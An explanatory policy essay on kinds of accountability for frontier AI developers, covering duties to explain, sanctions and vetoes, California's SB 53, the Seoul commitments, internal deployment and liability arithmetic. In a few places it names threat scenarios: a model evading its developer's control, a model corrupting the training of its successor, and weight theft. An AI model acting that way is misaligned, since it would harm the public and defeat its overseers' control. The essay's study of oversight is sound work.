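# Duties to explain, sanctions and vetoes: kinds of accountability in the oversight of frontier AI

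## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

A company that builds AI systems is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and perhaps make it face consequences. That overseer may be a regulator, a court, a legislature, a profession or the public. Overseers have three main powers: they can make the company explain itself, punish it, or block an action before the company takes it. Scholars of public administration developed most of the vocabulary of accountability with ministers and civil servants in mind, and they have never fully agreed on which of these powers count as accountability.

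### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. Because the most capable models change over time, legislators need a definition that lawyers can apply, and each legislature has written its own. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and a developer with efficient enough methods could build a leading model and stay below it.

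In ordinary discussion, catastrophic risk means the risk of very large and often irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or people losing control over an AI system. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the core of SB 53, defines it as any foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm must come from a single incident, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The scenarios legislators had in mind include a model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful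 human oversight, or evading its developer's control. They excluded risks from information that is already public.

### The parts of the definition

Much later work relies on a definition of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, which critics repeatedly accused of accountability deficits, and he wanted a way to establish whether such a deficit existed.

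The actor is the person or organisation that gives the account. In a large organisation it can be very hard to say who did what, because many people contribute to a decision and some of them have left by the time it goes wrong. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by treating the organisation itself as the actor. With frontier AI that usually means the company, though a parliamentary committee might prefer to summon the chief executive. If AI engineers had a disciplinary tribunal, as doctors do, it would look for the individual at fault.

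The forum is the party that receives the account. Bovens counts at least five kinds: political (elected representatives, voters, the media), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectors), professional (peers) and social (interest groups, clients, the public at large). A forum can be a party that never hired the actor or delegated anything to it, such as a court or a government that regulates an AI company. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives examples specific to AI, including outside groups that start an audit of a developer and publicise the results, and a manager who reviews AI developers' work.

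To give an account, an actor must be obliged by law, custom or its own promise to come forward, and it must give reasons as well as facts. A press release alone is not enough. The forum must then be able to question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, for example by approving the annual accounts or denouncing a policy.

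The last element of accountability is the possibility of consequences. Bovens preferred this word to "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward good conduct, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still win redress for people. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation or an embarrassing television appearance. They only have to be possible, so an actor that explains itself well and goes unpunished has still given account. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

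Kun finds the same parts of accountability in the Magna Carta of 1215, which is much older than the theory. Under clause 61, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to guard the charter. Any four of them could take a complaint to the king or his chief justice and claim immediate redress. If none came, the twenty-five could enforce the charter by armed force.

### A virtue and a mechanism

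People also use "accountability" much more loosely, as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010) separates the two uses. Accountability as a virtue is a quality of the actor, and an official who has it is open, fair and responsive. The 2007 definition describes accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement between actor and forum. The virtue is popular but hard to define. Between 2001 and 2006, members of the US Congress proposed between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term with "accountability" in the title, and most of them hardly used the word again.

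An AI company can have all or much of the virtue of accountability without being subject to a mechanism of accountability. It may test its models with great care, publish what it finds and listen to its critics, even though no outside body can call it to account. A careless company under a strict regulator is in the opposite position. Lawmakers can create the mechanism, and they do so in the hope of getting the virtue. A deficit in the mechanism, in Bovens's sense, is a loophole in the web of controls, which may exist for years before anyone behaves badly enough to reveal it.

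### Answerability and enforcement

The political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability differently, into answerability and enforcement. He made the distinction in a 1999 English chapter and kept the English terms when he later reworked it in Spanish as *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?* Answerability is the duty to inform and to justify, and enforcement is the capacity to punish those who break their duties. Under answerability, a forum can ask for facts (what did you do?) and for reasons (why did you do it?). For an AI developer, the results of a safety test are facts, and the argument that those results make a release acceptable is a reason. A company can disclose its test results in detail and still say little about why they make a release acceptable.

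Schedler uses Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–1983) to illustrate what both components need. A code of conduct required officials to declare their assets. The bureau meant to check the declarations never had the staff to do so, and the tribunal meant to punish offenders never existed because the legislature did not pass the law it needed. Officials could therefore file false declarations without fear of punishment. Corruption became extreme, and public disgust with it helped bring on the military coup of 1983.

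Answerability corresponds to the explaining and questioning in Bovens's definition, and enforcement to the harsher consequences. The two men disagree about whether a relation without any possible sanction still counts as accountability, which matters in practice for AI laws that consist mainly of duties to report.

Accountability differs from transparency, responsibility and liability. Transparency means that information is available. It becomes part of accountability only when a forum uses the information to question the actor. Responsibility means that an act is one's own to answer for, even if nobody can demand the answer. In Schedler's example, a premodern monarch could be responsible for a great deal while answering only to God and history. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can be missing even where the law punishes. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that California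 penalises frontier developers who fail to report critical safety incidents but has created no new liability for the harm that AI causes.

### Three powers and when they act

Those with the power to demand an explanation can require the company to provide information, justify its conduct and answer questions. Those with the power to punish can penalise it after someone has judged its conduct. A sanction is formal if the law provides for it and informal if it comes from customers, investors, staff or the press. The power to block has two forms. An ex ante veto stops an act before it happens, for example when an agency refuses to approve a model's release. A stop order halts or withdraws something already under way.

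| Power | Before the act | While it is under way | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | A risk assessment the company must file before release | Regular reports on how staff use a model | An incident report, a hearing |
| Punish | Only as a threat | Daily fines while a breach continues | A fine, damages, lost customers |
| Block | Ex ante veto | Stop order | Nothing left to block except the next act |

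Explanation has the most flexible timing of the three, since it can be required before or after a decision. Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, yet he also mentions ministers who must defend their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a council in Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is unconvinced. Schedler's definition covers future decisions as well as past ones. Punishment comes after an act and can influence it only because people foresee the punishment; Bovens notes that many actors adjust their policies because they expect a bad verdict. A veto must come before the act, which is one reason to ask whether it belongs under accountability or under the wider category of control.

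### Why internal use matters

"Before the act" depends on which act is meant. A model can pose risks before its release, because the developer's own staff have usually been working with it for some time by then. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public saw it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in finding and exploiting software flaws, inside the company on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and held it back from general sale, so a rule that applied only on general release would not have covered it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects that the most advanced future systems will also be used first inside the companies that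 build them.

Internal use also differs from customer use. Staff may run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because nobody has added the usual refusals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start training other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. The dangers that Delaney and colleagues list include an employee using such a model to develop a weapon, a model or person corrupting the training of the next model, and the theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

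Outsiders have little chance of noticing any of this. When a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals, and a regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and have access to monitoring data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise argues that a continued lack of visibility leaves policymakers poorly equipped to measure the risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk does at least cover internal use, because it names storage and use as well as deployment.

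### An invented case

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. It runs a kind of test described in a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Nineteen of the forty people with the model succeed, compared with four of the forty without it. The company's safety framework, a published statement of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, describes help of that sort as intolerable without sufficient safeguards. The managers want to release the model anyway. They have trained it to refuse such requests and think the refusals will mostly hold, and a rival's launch is three weeks away. Some of the company's safety staff think the refusals will fail within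 days.

Under a pure duty to publish, the company complies fully by posting a report with the test figures and its reasons for going ahead, and the model goes on sale the same morning. Biologists can now say in public that the safeguards are weak, and customers can cancel, but nobody can make the managers reply or delay the release. If an agency could also call the managers in and question them, the arrangement would move from transparency to answerability, but the model would still be on sale during the questioning. The duty to publish can affect the release only if the managers reconsider when they see the figures alongside their own argument. Real duties to publish are much like this one. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers, all of which are to publish something or report it to the state, although California, unlike the lawmakers in the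 invented case, attaches penalties.

Now suppose instead that the law forbids releasing such a model without adequate safeguards and sets a $50 million fine for violations. The model can still go on sale that morning. Some time later the regulator hears of the test, perhaps from an employee or because somebody has used the model in an attack. It demands the records, hears the company's defence, decides that the safeguards were inadequate and imposes the fine. By then, anyone who got past the model's refusals has already had its help. The fine also doesn't take the model off the market. That would need a stop order, and if the company had published the weights, even a stop order would not bring back the copies. Before the release, the fine is only a figure in the managers' calculations. If they think there is a one in two chance of having to pay it, they count it as $25 million and compare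 that with the value of a three-week head start.

Under an approval rule, the company cannot launch that morning. It must first send its results and its argument to an agency, whose staff ask questions and perhaps try to get past the model's refusals themselves. The agency may then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as sale to vetted laboratories only. The managers still make their case, but the agency makes the decision. The rival may launch in the meantime, unless the rule binds it too.

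Even so, the company's researchers have been using a version of the model that refuses no requests since the week training ended, and a rule about release does not cover that use. Lawmakers could also require approval for internal use or for training. An agency with a veto over training would have to decide before anyone could run the test with the novices, because the model would not exist yet.

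## Whether a duty to explain is accountability when nothing follows

In the invented case, the company met a pure duty to publish and put its model on sale the same morning. Some scholars would deny that anyone had held the company to account. They argue that an arrangement counts as accountability only if it can change what the actor does, and that explaining a decision gives the actor no reason to decide differently when nothing depends on the explanation. A duty to explain without consequences is then only transparency, however full the explanation. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject one of them.

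### The case for requiring sanctions

The argument draws heavily on the economic theory of principals and agents, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may want something different. When their aims do differ, talk alone will not stop the agent from pursuing its own. The usual example is voters and their government. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2005) quotes a definition of this kind from Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, who call a government accountable if voters can tell whether it is acting in their interest and can sanction it appropriately.

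In the best-known wording of this view, Schedler (1999) wrote that exposing misdeeds without imposing material consequences will usually look like "acts of window dressing rather than real restraints on power". *Social Accountability and Service Delivery Effectiveness* (Aston and Zimmer Santos, 2022) describes how development agencies such as the World Bank adopted his definition, and with it the idea that punishment is a stronger part of accountability than questioning. It also quotes the political scientist Aries Arugay, who went further and called sanctions a *sine qua non* of accountability.

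Jonathan Fox, who studies accountability in international development, offered a finer classification in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007). He divided transparency into opaque and clear, and accountability into soft and hard. The examples in the table apply his categories to the invented case.

| Category | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque transparency | Information that is unreliable or does not reveal how the institution behaves | "We tested the model extensively" |
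| Clear transparency | Reliable information about conduct and about who is responsible for it | The novices' success rates with and without the model, and the names of the managers who approved the release |
| Soft accountability | A duty to justify the conduct and answer for it | An agency questions those managers |
| Hard accountability | Answerability plus the possibility of sanctions, compensation or a remedy | The agency can also fine the company |

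In Fox's scheme, clear transparency overlaps with soft accountability, because an institution that has to produce reliable information about its own conduct is to some extent answering for it. Opaque transparency does not, so a company could publish hundreds of pages without being accountable even in the soft sense.

Fox and Schedler are the most likely to support the argument, but neither accepts its whole conclusion. Fox thinks soft accountability is incomplete but still calls it accountability. Schedler called exposure without punishment a "diminished" form of accountability, so he also counts it as accountability. Only someone like Arugay, or a strict principal–agent theorist, can say that the company in the invented case would remain unaccountable even if an agency questioned its managers for a week.

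### Whether accountability must be able to change conduct

The political theorist Mark Philp leaves sanctions out of his definition of accountability. He defines a person as accountable for some matter when another person or body can require them to report on their conduct and to explain or justify it. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, Philp (2009) complains that theorists often distort the concept to serve their models and normative principles. The premise that accountability must change conduct seems to be an example. People may want accountability because it changes conduct, but an arrangement that fails to do so can still be accountability. A minister who is about to retire, and who defends a policy to a committee without changing it, has still given an account.

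Philp's definition relies on the word "require", and a defender of sanctions can fairly ask how an explanation is required if the actor can refuse without penalty. But a penalty for refusing to explain is different from a penalty for the conduct itself. A court can punish a witness who refuses to testify, even if the testimony could not lead to any penalty for the witness. Philp's definition needs some pressure against silence, from law or strong custom, but no penalty for what the explanation reveals. Much of the dispute over sanctions conflates these two penalties, and AI laws can contain either without the other.

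Truth commissions are a hard case for definitions of accountability that require punishment. States set them up to investigate abuses under an earlier regime or during a war. President Patricio Aylwin of Chile, for example, created one in April 1990 to investigate the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship. Truth commissions usually have no power to convict anyone, but Schedler still counted the Chilean and South African ones as agencies of accountability. According to Fernandez Torne (2015), in *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate*, Schedler regarded accountability as a "radial" concept. Its central examples combine information, justification and punishment, while its outlying examples lack one or more of these. Elections provide only the punishment, because voters can remove a politician without hearing any explanation.

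South Africa's truth commission could summon witnesses, and it offered amnesty only to perpetrators who fully disclosed their crimes, so they confessed under threat of prosecution. Chile's truth commission could not compel testimony. The Chilean case is therefore better evidence that people use the word "accountability" even when there is no punishment, although Schedler would reply that public exposure is itself a soft punishment.

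Fernandez Torne considers a case in which a commission recommends prosecutions and the attorney general declines to bring them. There is still answerability if the attorney general has to justify the refusal, but if nobody obtains a justification, there is no accountability of any kind.

Bovens takes a position between Philp and the advocates of sanctions, since he requires that consequences be possible but counts informal ones. His definition excludes only cases in which nobody could make the actor worse off, and a large company with customers and staff is hardly ever in that position. The test may therefore be too generous, because almost any public statement by a company might pass it. Bovens himself has warned that accountability is an ever-expanding concept, and Fox (2022), in *Accountability Keywords*, notes that people who have seen governments break their promises may take the word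 to mean reporting done for appearances.

It is therefore doubtful that accountability must, by definition, be able to change conduct. It is still sensible to demand this of a law meant to prevent catastrophes. A legislator could accept Philp's definition of accountability and still consider a duty to explain useless if explaining gives a company no reason to behave differently.

### When having to explain changes a decision

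Psychologists have tested whether expecting to explain a judgement changes how people make it. Experimenters typically tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody, and compare them with others who answer in private. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that expecting to justify a judgement can make people think harder and more self-critically, but only under rather narrow conditions. People need to learn of the requirement before they form an opinion, and without knowing what the audience thinks. They also need to believe that the audience cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached the judgement than in a particular outcome.

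Other arrangements produce worse reasoning. People who know the audience's views tend to shift towards them, because that takes less effort than thinking the question through. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. Even careful thought doesn't always improve judgment, because people who expect to justify themselves sometimes give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps for fear of seeming to have overlooked something.

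Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) shows that it matters when people learn they must explain a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, some with the incriminating material first and some with the exonerating material first, and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it largely avoided this error. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help.

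This favours requiring AI developers to file their reasons while the release decision is still open. Managers who must set out, before testing begins, which results would stop a release may consider objections to their own view. By launch week they have committed staff and money, so a report due on the day of release is likely to defend a decision already made. A forum that wants candid reasoning should also avoid telling the company too exactly which answer will satisfy it, though this is difficult for a regulator that is expected to publish clear guidance.

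These experiments only partly refute the premise that having to explain a decision gives no reason to change it. Lerner and Tetlock note that accountability usually implies some negative consequence for a poor justification, if only a disdainful look, so the participants did not believe that nothing would follow. They were also individuals explaining their own judgements. In a company, a lawyer may write the explanation after an executive has made the decision, so the pressure to think falls on the lawyer instead of the executive.

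### Accountability based on trust

Mansbridge also disputes the same premise, because it assumes an agent who wants to do something the principal would dislike, and she thinks this is often false. In her selection model, the principal picks an agent who already wants to act as the principal would wish, and then largely leaves the agent alone. She compares this to winning a horse race by choosing a horse that wants to run. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, adds that the model is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and need to act flexibly.

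Under this model, explanation keeps the two parties informed about each other, and the agent gives reasons because both care about the result. Mansbridge distinguishes narrative accountability, in which the agent explains, from deliberative accountability, in which the principal can also respond and press the agent further. One of her proposals would let citizens trigger compulsory public hearings at which the officials behind an unpopular policy must answer objections.

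Mansbridge also thinks sanctions can do harm. In a psychological experiment she cites, two groups solved puzzles over three sessions. One group was never paid, and the other was paid only in the second session. In the third session, while the experimenter was out of the room, those who had been paid did fewer puzzles than the others. She concludes that outside incentives can drive out the wish to do a task well for its own sake. The experiment used rewards, however, so applying this conclusion to punishment requires a further inference.

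AI developers fit Mansbridge's description of agents who face unpredictable decisions, need flexibility and are hard to monitor. They fit her conditions for trusting such agents much less well. Those conditions are that the agent has its own reasons for wanting what the principal wants, and that the principal has good information about those reasons. A company with a rival three weeks behind it has a motive that the public does not share. The secrecy that makes its internal work hard to monitor also makes its motives hard to judge. Mansbridge's model also depends on being able to remove a representative who turns out badly, but the public did not select the AI company and has no comparable way to remove it.

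Mansbridge would keep a modest amount of monitoring and sanction even for honest and competent officials, because a system that relies on good motives may otherwise break down. In later work she described accountability through sanctions as most appropriate where distrust is justified, but warned that it creates more distrust. Her argument supports light sanctions for people who have earned trust, but gives little support to a duty to explain that carries no sanction for companies whose trustworthiness is disputed.

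### What the field evidence shows about sanctions

If the principal–agent view were right, duties to explain would work noticeably better with sanctions attached. In a background paper for the Global Partnership for Social Accountability, a World Bank programme that supports citizens' efforts to hold public services to account, Aston and Zimmer Santos looked for evidence of this. They began with 11 of the largest and most cited reviews in the field, which mentioned sanctions 158 times. Only 21 of those mentions were empirical. Most of the others were theory or remarks that sanctions had been missing.

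They then examined 35 cases from 17 low- and middle-income countries. In about half, they could link sanctions with moderate confidence to some short-term improvement, such as fewer absent teachers or better textbooks. The gains almost never lasted. Close to half of the cases also had substantial negative effects, including reprisals against whistleblowers, damaged morale and even reduced transparency. A quarter of the cases relied on collaboration at certain times or in certain places, and these instances were on average slightly more successful than those in which sanctions were a central strategy.

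These results are a reason for caution about the claim that sanctions are what make accountability work, but they do not show that explanation works without sanctions. In the same count of empirical references, Aston and Zimmer Santos found none to "answerability", so there was even less evidence for the supposedly weaker component. Many of the sanctions were also threatened more often than imposed. In the limited data from India and Nepal, formal penalties followed in fewer than 5% of cases, and across nearly 3,000 Indian public schools only one head teacher reported ever dismissing a teacher for repeated absence. The sanctions were usually aimed at nurses, teachers, local officials and contractors, who are far less powerful than a company with a large legal department.

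Disclosure has worked better where someone could use it. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, describes a survey in Uganda which found that almost 80% of grants for primary school materials never reached the schools. The government began publishing the transfers in newspapers and on school notice boards, and a later survey put the loss at 20%. A later analysis found that the information had played a critical part, but that other reforms also helped explain the fall. In Zanesville, Ohio, residents of a mostly African-American area had gone without proper access to clean water for more than fifty years. A map made from the water company's open data helped them win $10.9 million, but they had to go to court to get it. GSDRC found no evidence that open data strengthens accountability mechanisms where these are lacking.

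### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were something close to a trial of explanation without penalties. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed then and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. One heading describes the signatories as "accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. There was no penalty for a company that broke these promises, and no body was responsible for deciding whether one had.

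METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, that twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published frameworks. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI were among those that had not. The commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind had done so days before the Seoul summit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft, which it said it would replace within three months. It published the replacement in August 2025, about three months late.

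Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no framework before the summit, and each published one in February 2025, within days of the deadline. The dated public promise therefore probably led some companies to publish, though they may also have been preparing for regulation. Companies that published nothing faced no formal penalty. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company has followed it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was keeping them. The dispute went no further because nobody had the authority to demand the relevant records or rule on who was right.

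The Seoul commitments fare worse under Philp's definition than under Bovens's, even though Philp's leaves out sanctions. They arguably meet Bovens's definition in a weak form, since the companies had bound themselves by a promise and could suffer bad publicity for breaking it. Philp's definition requires that somebody be able to demand the explanation, and nobody could. The commitments most lacked a forum with the right to an answer, and a fine for dangerous conduct would have been little use without one.

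Some legislators have since made part of the promise compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, also make the best case for beginning with disclosure. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets policymakers act in the meantime. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies check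 the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The approach takes its name, "trust but verify", from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

This defence does not assume that explanation changes the company's conduct. Even if every manager ignored the exercise, the state would learn more about how companies test their models and where the tests fall short. It could then use that knowledge to set a threshold or require a safeguard. A veto or a fine imposed today would have to rest on standards that hardly anybody knows how to write. Gaining this knowledge first is a serious advantage for a regulator that expects to operate for decades.

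But the argument depends on companies disclosing useful information. If what they publish is opaque in Fox's sense, legislators will learn little from it, however much there is. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their proposal also relies on officials who can verify what companies tell them, so they are defending a duty to explain to someone who can check, which the Seoul commitments never created.

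The argument also does not show that the later rules will come, or come in time. Evidence alone does not produce legislation, and companies that have grown used to a reporting law may lobby against anything stricter. The most persuasive evidence of a danger also tends to be an incident. When harms are small and frequent, a legislature can learn from the early ones and prevent the rest, but the first clear evidence of a catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe the rules were supposed to prevent.

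In the meantime the public has to live with whatever the companies decide. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes roughly this objection. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed, which would have required reasonable safeguards and told companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI argues that such a rule gives the public recourse against a company that fails to protect it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues could answer that nobody yet knows well enough what counts as reasonable. That may be true of many safeguards, but the reply is weaker in the invented case, where some of the company's own safety staff expect the safeguards to fail.

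## How far punishment after the event can prevent catastrophe

ARI wants the public to have recourse against companies that fail to protect it. Such recourse can prevent harm only through deterrence, which means that companies take more care because they expect to be punished if they don't. Deterrence works fairly well for many ordinary accidents. For example, a delivery firm that expects to pay for every pedestrian its vans injure has a reason to train its drivers without an official telling it how.

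### Liability and safety regulation

A state can control a dangerous activity by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards (liability), or by setting requirements that apply whether or not any harm follows (safety regulation). The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

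Liability works well where companies understand their risks better than officials do. A company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, while an ill-informed regulator may demand useless precautions and miss necessary ones. AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator. The threat of a lawsuit also gives them a reason to look for dangers, though it can't make them guard against dangers they fail to find.

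Liability also costs little to administer, because courts act only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must visit everyone, including the careful. This saves a lot of money when the state has millions of drivers to supervise, but little for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers.

One argument for regulation is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A company can lose no more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose only their shares. Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" when it could not pay what a court might order. The further the harm exceeds such a company's assets, the less effect the threat of damages has on it.

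The chance that a developer would escape a lawsuit is another reason to favour regulation, and with AI that chance could be considerable. If a terrorist group made a weapon with a model's help, the victims' lawyers would have to identify the model, show that its help made a difference, and show that the developer should have prevented it. Much of the evidence would be on the developer's own servers, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no working court to hear the case.

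Shavell's formal version of the argument, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that neither liability nor regulation alone leads to the right amount of care, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A rule can set a minimum, and the fear of damages can push a company beyond it where the company knows of a danger that the regulator has missed.

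### The arithmetic of a ruinous harm

A company's limited assets weaken deterrence by an amount that is simple to calculate. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of a disaster by q, and the disaster would do harm worth L. The precaution is then worth q × L to society, which should want the company to take it if it costs less than that.

The company makes a different calculation. It pays only if the disaster happens and somebody then makes it pay, which has a chance of d. It also cannot pay more than its total wealth, W. To the company, the precaution is therefore worth

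q × d × (the smaller of L and W).

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm, and would have an even chance of being made to pay. A precaution that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society, but only 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 million, to the company. If the precaution costs $300 million, society should want it, but a company that considers only its expected legal bill will not take it.

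The table keeps the same company and the same precaution and changes only the size of the harm.

| Harm (L) | Worth of the precaution to society | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million |

The company's incentive to prevent harm grows with the size of the harm up to $100 billion, then stops growing. Even below that limit, the incentive is only half as large as it should be. The company gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce the harm from a disaster from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

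If only half of injurers ever pay, a court can double the damages for those who do, so that expected damages again equal the harm. This would work for a $10 billion harm, since the company could pay $20 billion. It would not work for a $1 trillion harm, because ordinary damages would already take everything the company has. Even if the company were certain to face judgment, the precaution would be worth only $100 million to it, a tenth of its worth to society.

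The numbers are invented, and the model omits several motives. Managers may want to avoid deaths whatever the cost to the company, and a founder may fear bankruptcy more than the formula implies. But a company close to failure has little to lose and might take a risk that a richer rival would refuse. Different assumptions change the size of the gap, but a gap remains whenever the harm far exceeds what the company is worth.

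### Punishing a breach before any harm

The calculation so far concerns a sanction for causing harm. A legislature can also punish a company for breaking a duty, such as a duty to test or monitor a model, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then weighs the cost of complying against the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

A fine for a missing safeguard can be far smaller than the damage from a catastrophe. If the chance of paying is one half, a fine of just over $2 billion makes a $1 billion precaution worth taking. A company worth $100 billion can pay that, so its limited wealth no longer weakens the deterrent. Punishment may also be more likely, because a regulator can find a missing safeguard at any time and doesn't have to prove that it caused anything.

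Two complaints against OpenAI in 2026 did not depend on anyone having come to harm. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping to its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) noted that California law had made those commitments binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group complained again in September, this time that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Both complaints are a campaign group's claims, not findings by a court or regulator.

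Somebody must write a duty before anyone can be punished for breaching it, so the regulator's ignorance matters again. California partly avoids this problem by holding developers to frameworks they wrote themselves. The duty can then draw on the company's knowledge, but the company also has a reason to promise less.

Fines must also be large enough to deter violations, and at present they are small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue. If a company has an even chance of having to pay that fine, avoiding it justifies spending no more than $500,000 on compliance. The $2 billion fine in the example would equal about eleven days of Anthropic's revenue, which would hurt the company but hardly ruin it.

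### Ways to make the threat stronger

Courts may count violations separately, which strengthens the case for punishment. Ten unfiled reports might then cost a company $10 million instead of $1 million. But if the company had a 50% chance of having to pay, it would have to expect 2,000 violations at $1 million each before a $1 billion precaution paid for itself. Developers release only a few major models a year, and a decision to leave out a safeguard may count as only one violation.

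A better reply is that courts can do more than take money. They can issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop a practice or adopt a safeguard. If the company disobeys, the court can impose further penalties until it complies, so the size of the original fine matters much less. An injunction can also protect people from the next incident. But a plaintiff usually has to point to something the company has already done, so an injunction prevents a catastrophe only if a smaller incident or an obvious breach comes first and the court acts in time.

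Personal liability targets the people who make the decisions. In a June 2026 complaint over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians, though the suit has little to do with catastrophic risk. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and an injunction. No executive could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so personal liability adds almost nothing to W. But a manager who might approve a gamble with shareholders' money may refuse one that risks their own house or career, and the threat of prison does not depend on anyone's wealth. Personal liability could also lead managers to keep doubts out of writing, which would make it even harder to show who made a decision.

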